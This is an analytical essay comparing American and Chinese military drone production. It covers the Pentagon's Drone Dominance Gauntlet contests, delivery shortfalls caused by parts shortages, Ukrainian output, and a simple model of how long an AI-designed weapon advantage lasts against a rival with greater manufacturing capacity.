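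Some civilian drone suppliers already offer military equipment. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes exhibitors selling 100-kilometre data links, radar-absorbing coatings and a target-recognition module for 10-inch FPV drones. The company behind the module is small and probably looking for army contracts, so its brochure is weak evidence of what it could deliver. Defense One (2025) reports that large state-owned defence firms still dominate Chinese production of military drones, and that universities and private companies share the work. Conversion would add to an arms industry that already accounts for more than a quarter of world sales of military drones.

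### The American drive for small drones

The United States is trying to create a small-drone industry that doesn't depend on Chinese parts. An official estimate cited in American Affairs put national capacity at 100,000 drones a year. In December 2025 the Pentagon started Drone Dominance, a $1 billion programme that buys one-way attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the entries, and the best-scoring companies get the biggest orders.

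Under the original plan, described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, twelve companies would supply 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first round. In the last round, five companies would supply 150,000 at $2,300 each. All the rounds together would supply about 340,000 drones over two years, but the Department of War now says only that it intends to buy over 200,000 by 2027. In Senate testimony, West (2026), who runs the Pentagon office in charge of the programme, gave the deadline as January 2028.

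Deliveries have been slow. The first-round winners were due to deliver half their drones in two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that after more than five months they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Inspectors had not yet accepted all of the delivered drones. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that meet the rules against Chinese components.

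By comparison, the Ukrainian company SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, according to its British partner Skycutter in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). At that rate, SkyFall would match five months of American deliveries in just over three days. Skycutter won the first Gauntlet with a SkyFall drone that the two companies had redesigned without Chinese parts. So the companies adapted the design easily, but making the new version in Ukrainian quantities still depends on how many non-Chinese parts suppliers can provide.

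The drones improved quickly between the first and second rounds. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, all 11 models in the second round's long-distance test flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of first-round drones had managed 10. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports orders of 14,000 from Neros, a start-up founded by drone racers, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy.

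The orders from both rounds come to about 82,000 drones. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions later. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous systems, on top of a $53.6 billion budget request for drones and defences against them. Congress has to approve both. Much of the spending so far has gone on defence against drones. Of the more than 25,000 systems the Pentagon sent to its Middle East command in 2026, only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

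The army has also tried to use factories it already owns. Its SkyFoundry scheme aimed to make 10,000 drones a month by the end of September 2026 without new construction (Schere, 2025, *Army's initial sprint to produce 10,000 drones a month won't require MILCON*). The army does not appear to have published any output figures. The arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, can print frames, but Defense-Aerospace's *Army Pushes 3D-Printed Drone Production Through SkyFoundry Network* (2025) reports shortages of motors and other parts. Schadlow argues in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War* that an army which makes its own drones could miss the improvements that private competitors develop.

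Feldmann and Keselman think the country could go much faster. They propose making a million drones a year within 12 months, ten million in the third year and 100 million by the fifth, for a total of $25 billion to $30 billion. Even at a Ukrainian price of $300 each, $30 billion would buy only 100 million drones, which is one year's output at the final rate.

### Can flexibility make up for size?

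The case for industrial size is strongest in a long war. An army that loses thousands of drones a day needs replacements more than it needs the best drone, and the country with more motor and battery plants can keep supplying them. China could also restrict exports of parts to its enemies, and it has already imposed limited restrictions on exports to Ukraine. According to a RUSI commentary, China's advantage in scale extends to AI. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and its leading AI models are cheap and openly available. Those models may be good enough for much of the work of adapting a weapon to a factory.

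Hacker, a defence analyst who wants America to plan for mobilisation, doubts that industrial size would decide a war. China might build large numbers of the wrong weapons, or its firms might adapt too slowly when the war changed. If American companies produced countermeasures faster, a larger Chinese stock of weapons could become much less useful. He also notes that America and its closest allies together rival China on many economic measures.

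The alliance argument depends on shipping and politics. Hacker warns that production plans that rely on distant partners need military plans to keep materials moving. Korean batteries are of little use to American drone factories if ships can't carry them across the Pacific. Allies may also keep their output for themselves. But the Modern War Institute's *An Alliance-Enhanced Defense Industrial Base* argues that the United States has too few factories to sustain a large war alone, and the figures for batteries and circuit boards support this.

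Flexibility helps more with drones than with shells, but it is not unique to the West. Chinese phone and car makers bring out new models quickly, and Hacker's argument that free markets adapted better in the Second World War may not apply well to private firms competing in China today.

### How long a design lead must last

Suppose one country's AI designs a weapon worth e of the old ones. The rival makes k times as many weapons a month and starts delivering copies L months after the leader's first deliveries. Until then it goes on making the old weapon. If e is greater than k, and k is greater than 1, the rival catches up in total useful output at month

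t = L × k(e − 1) / [e(k − 1)]

The table assumes that the new weapon is worth five old ones.

| Rival's monthly output | Catches up if copying takes 6 months | Catches up if copying takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the leader's | Month 9.6 | Month 28.8 |
| Three times | Month 7.2 | Month 21.6 |
| Four times | Month 6.4 | Month 19.2 |
| Five times or more | Leader never ahead | Leader never ahead |

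A better design can overcome a rival's advantage in numbers only if it is better by a larger factor than that advantage, however long the lead in design lasts. China makes about three times as many vehicles as the United States, so a fivefold improvement in something car plants could make would put the United States ahead for a while. China's advantage in small drones is probably well over tenfold, so a fivefold improvement would not close the gap.

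L can also be much shorter than the gap between the two countries' AI. Suppose the leader needs 18 months to retool and test after its AI finishes the design, and the rival steals the drawings six months into that period. If the rival also needs 18 months, L is six months. If the rival's factories suit the weapon better and it needs only 12 months, both countries start deliveries at the same time and L is zero. The leader therefore has to keep the design secret while it retools and tests.

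After the weapon enters combat, the enemy can recover wreckage and copy it. Copying a working machine is easier than inventing one, so the enemy could manage with a weaker AI. Copying can still take years if nobody treats it as urgent. The Pentagon showed LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed-136 drone, almost three years after Russia began firing the original at Ukraine in September 2022.

Companies that lead in small drones seem not to stay ahead for long. Skycutter won the first Gauntlet contest by about 12 points in March 2026 but came fourth in the long-range category of the second, about six months later, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. The two contests used different tests, so the scores are only a rough guide to how long a lead lasts. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that, before the bomber-drone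 round that November, one American company built a prototype in two and a half weeks.

A country with better AI could respond by releasing new designs faster than its rival can copy them. If copying takes six months and the leader changes its design every two, the rival's copies stay about three versions behind. This pace is realistic for software, which the leader can encrypt and update without retooling. It is much less realistic for a missile body that needs new dies and a year of tests, although the rival's copy needs its own dies and tests too.
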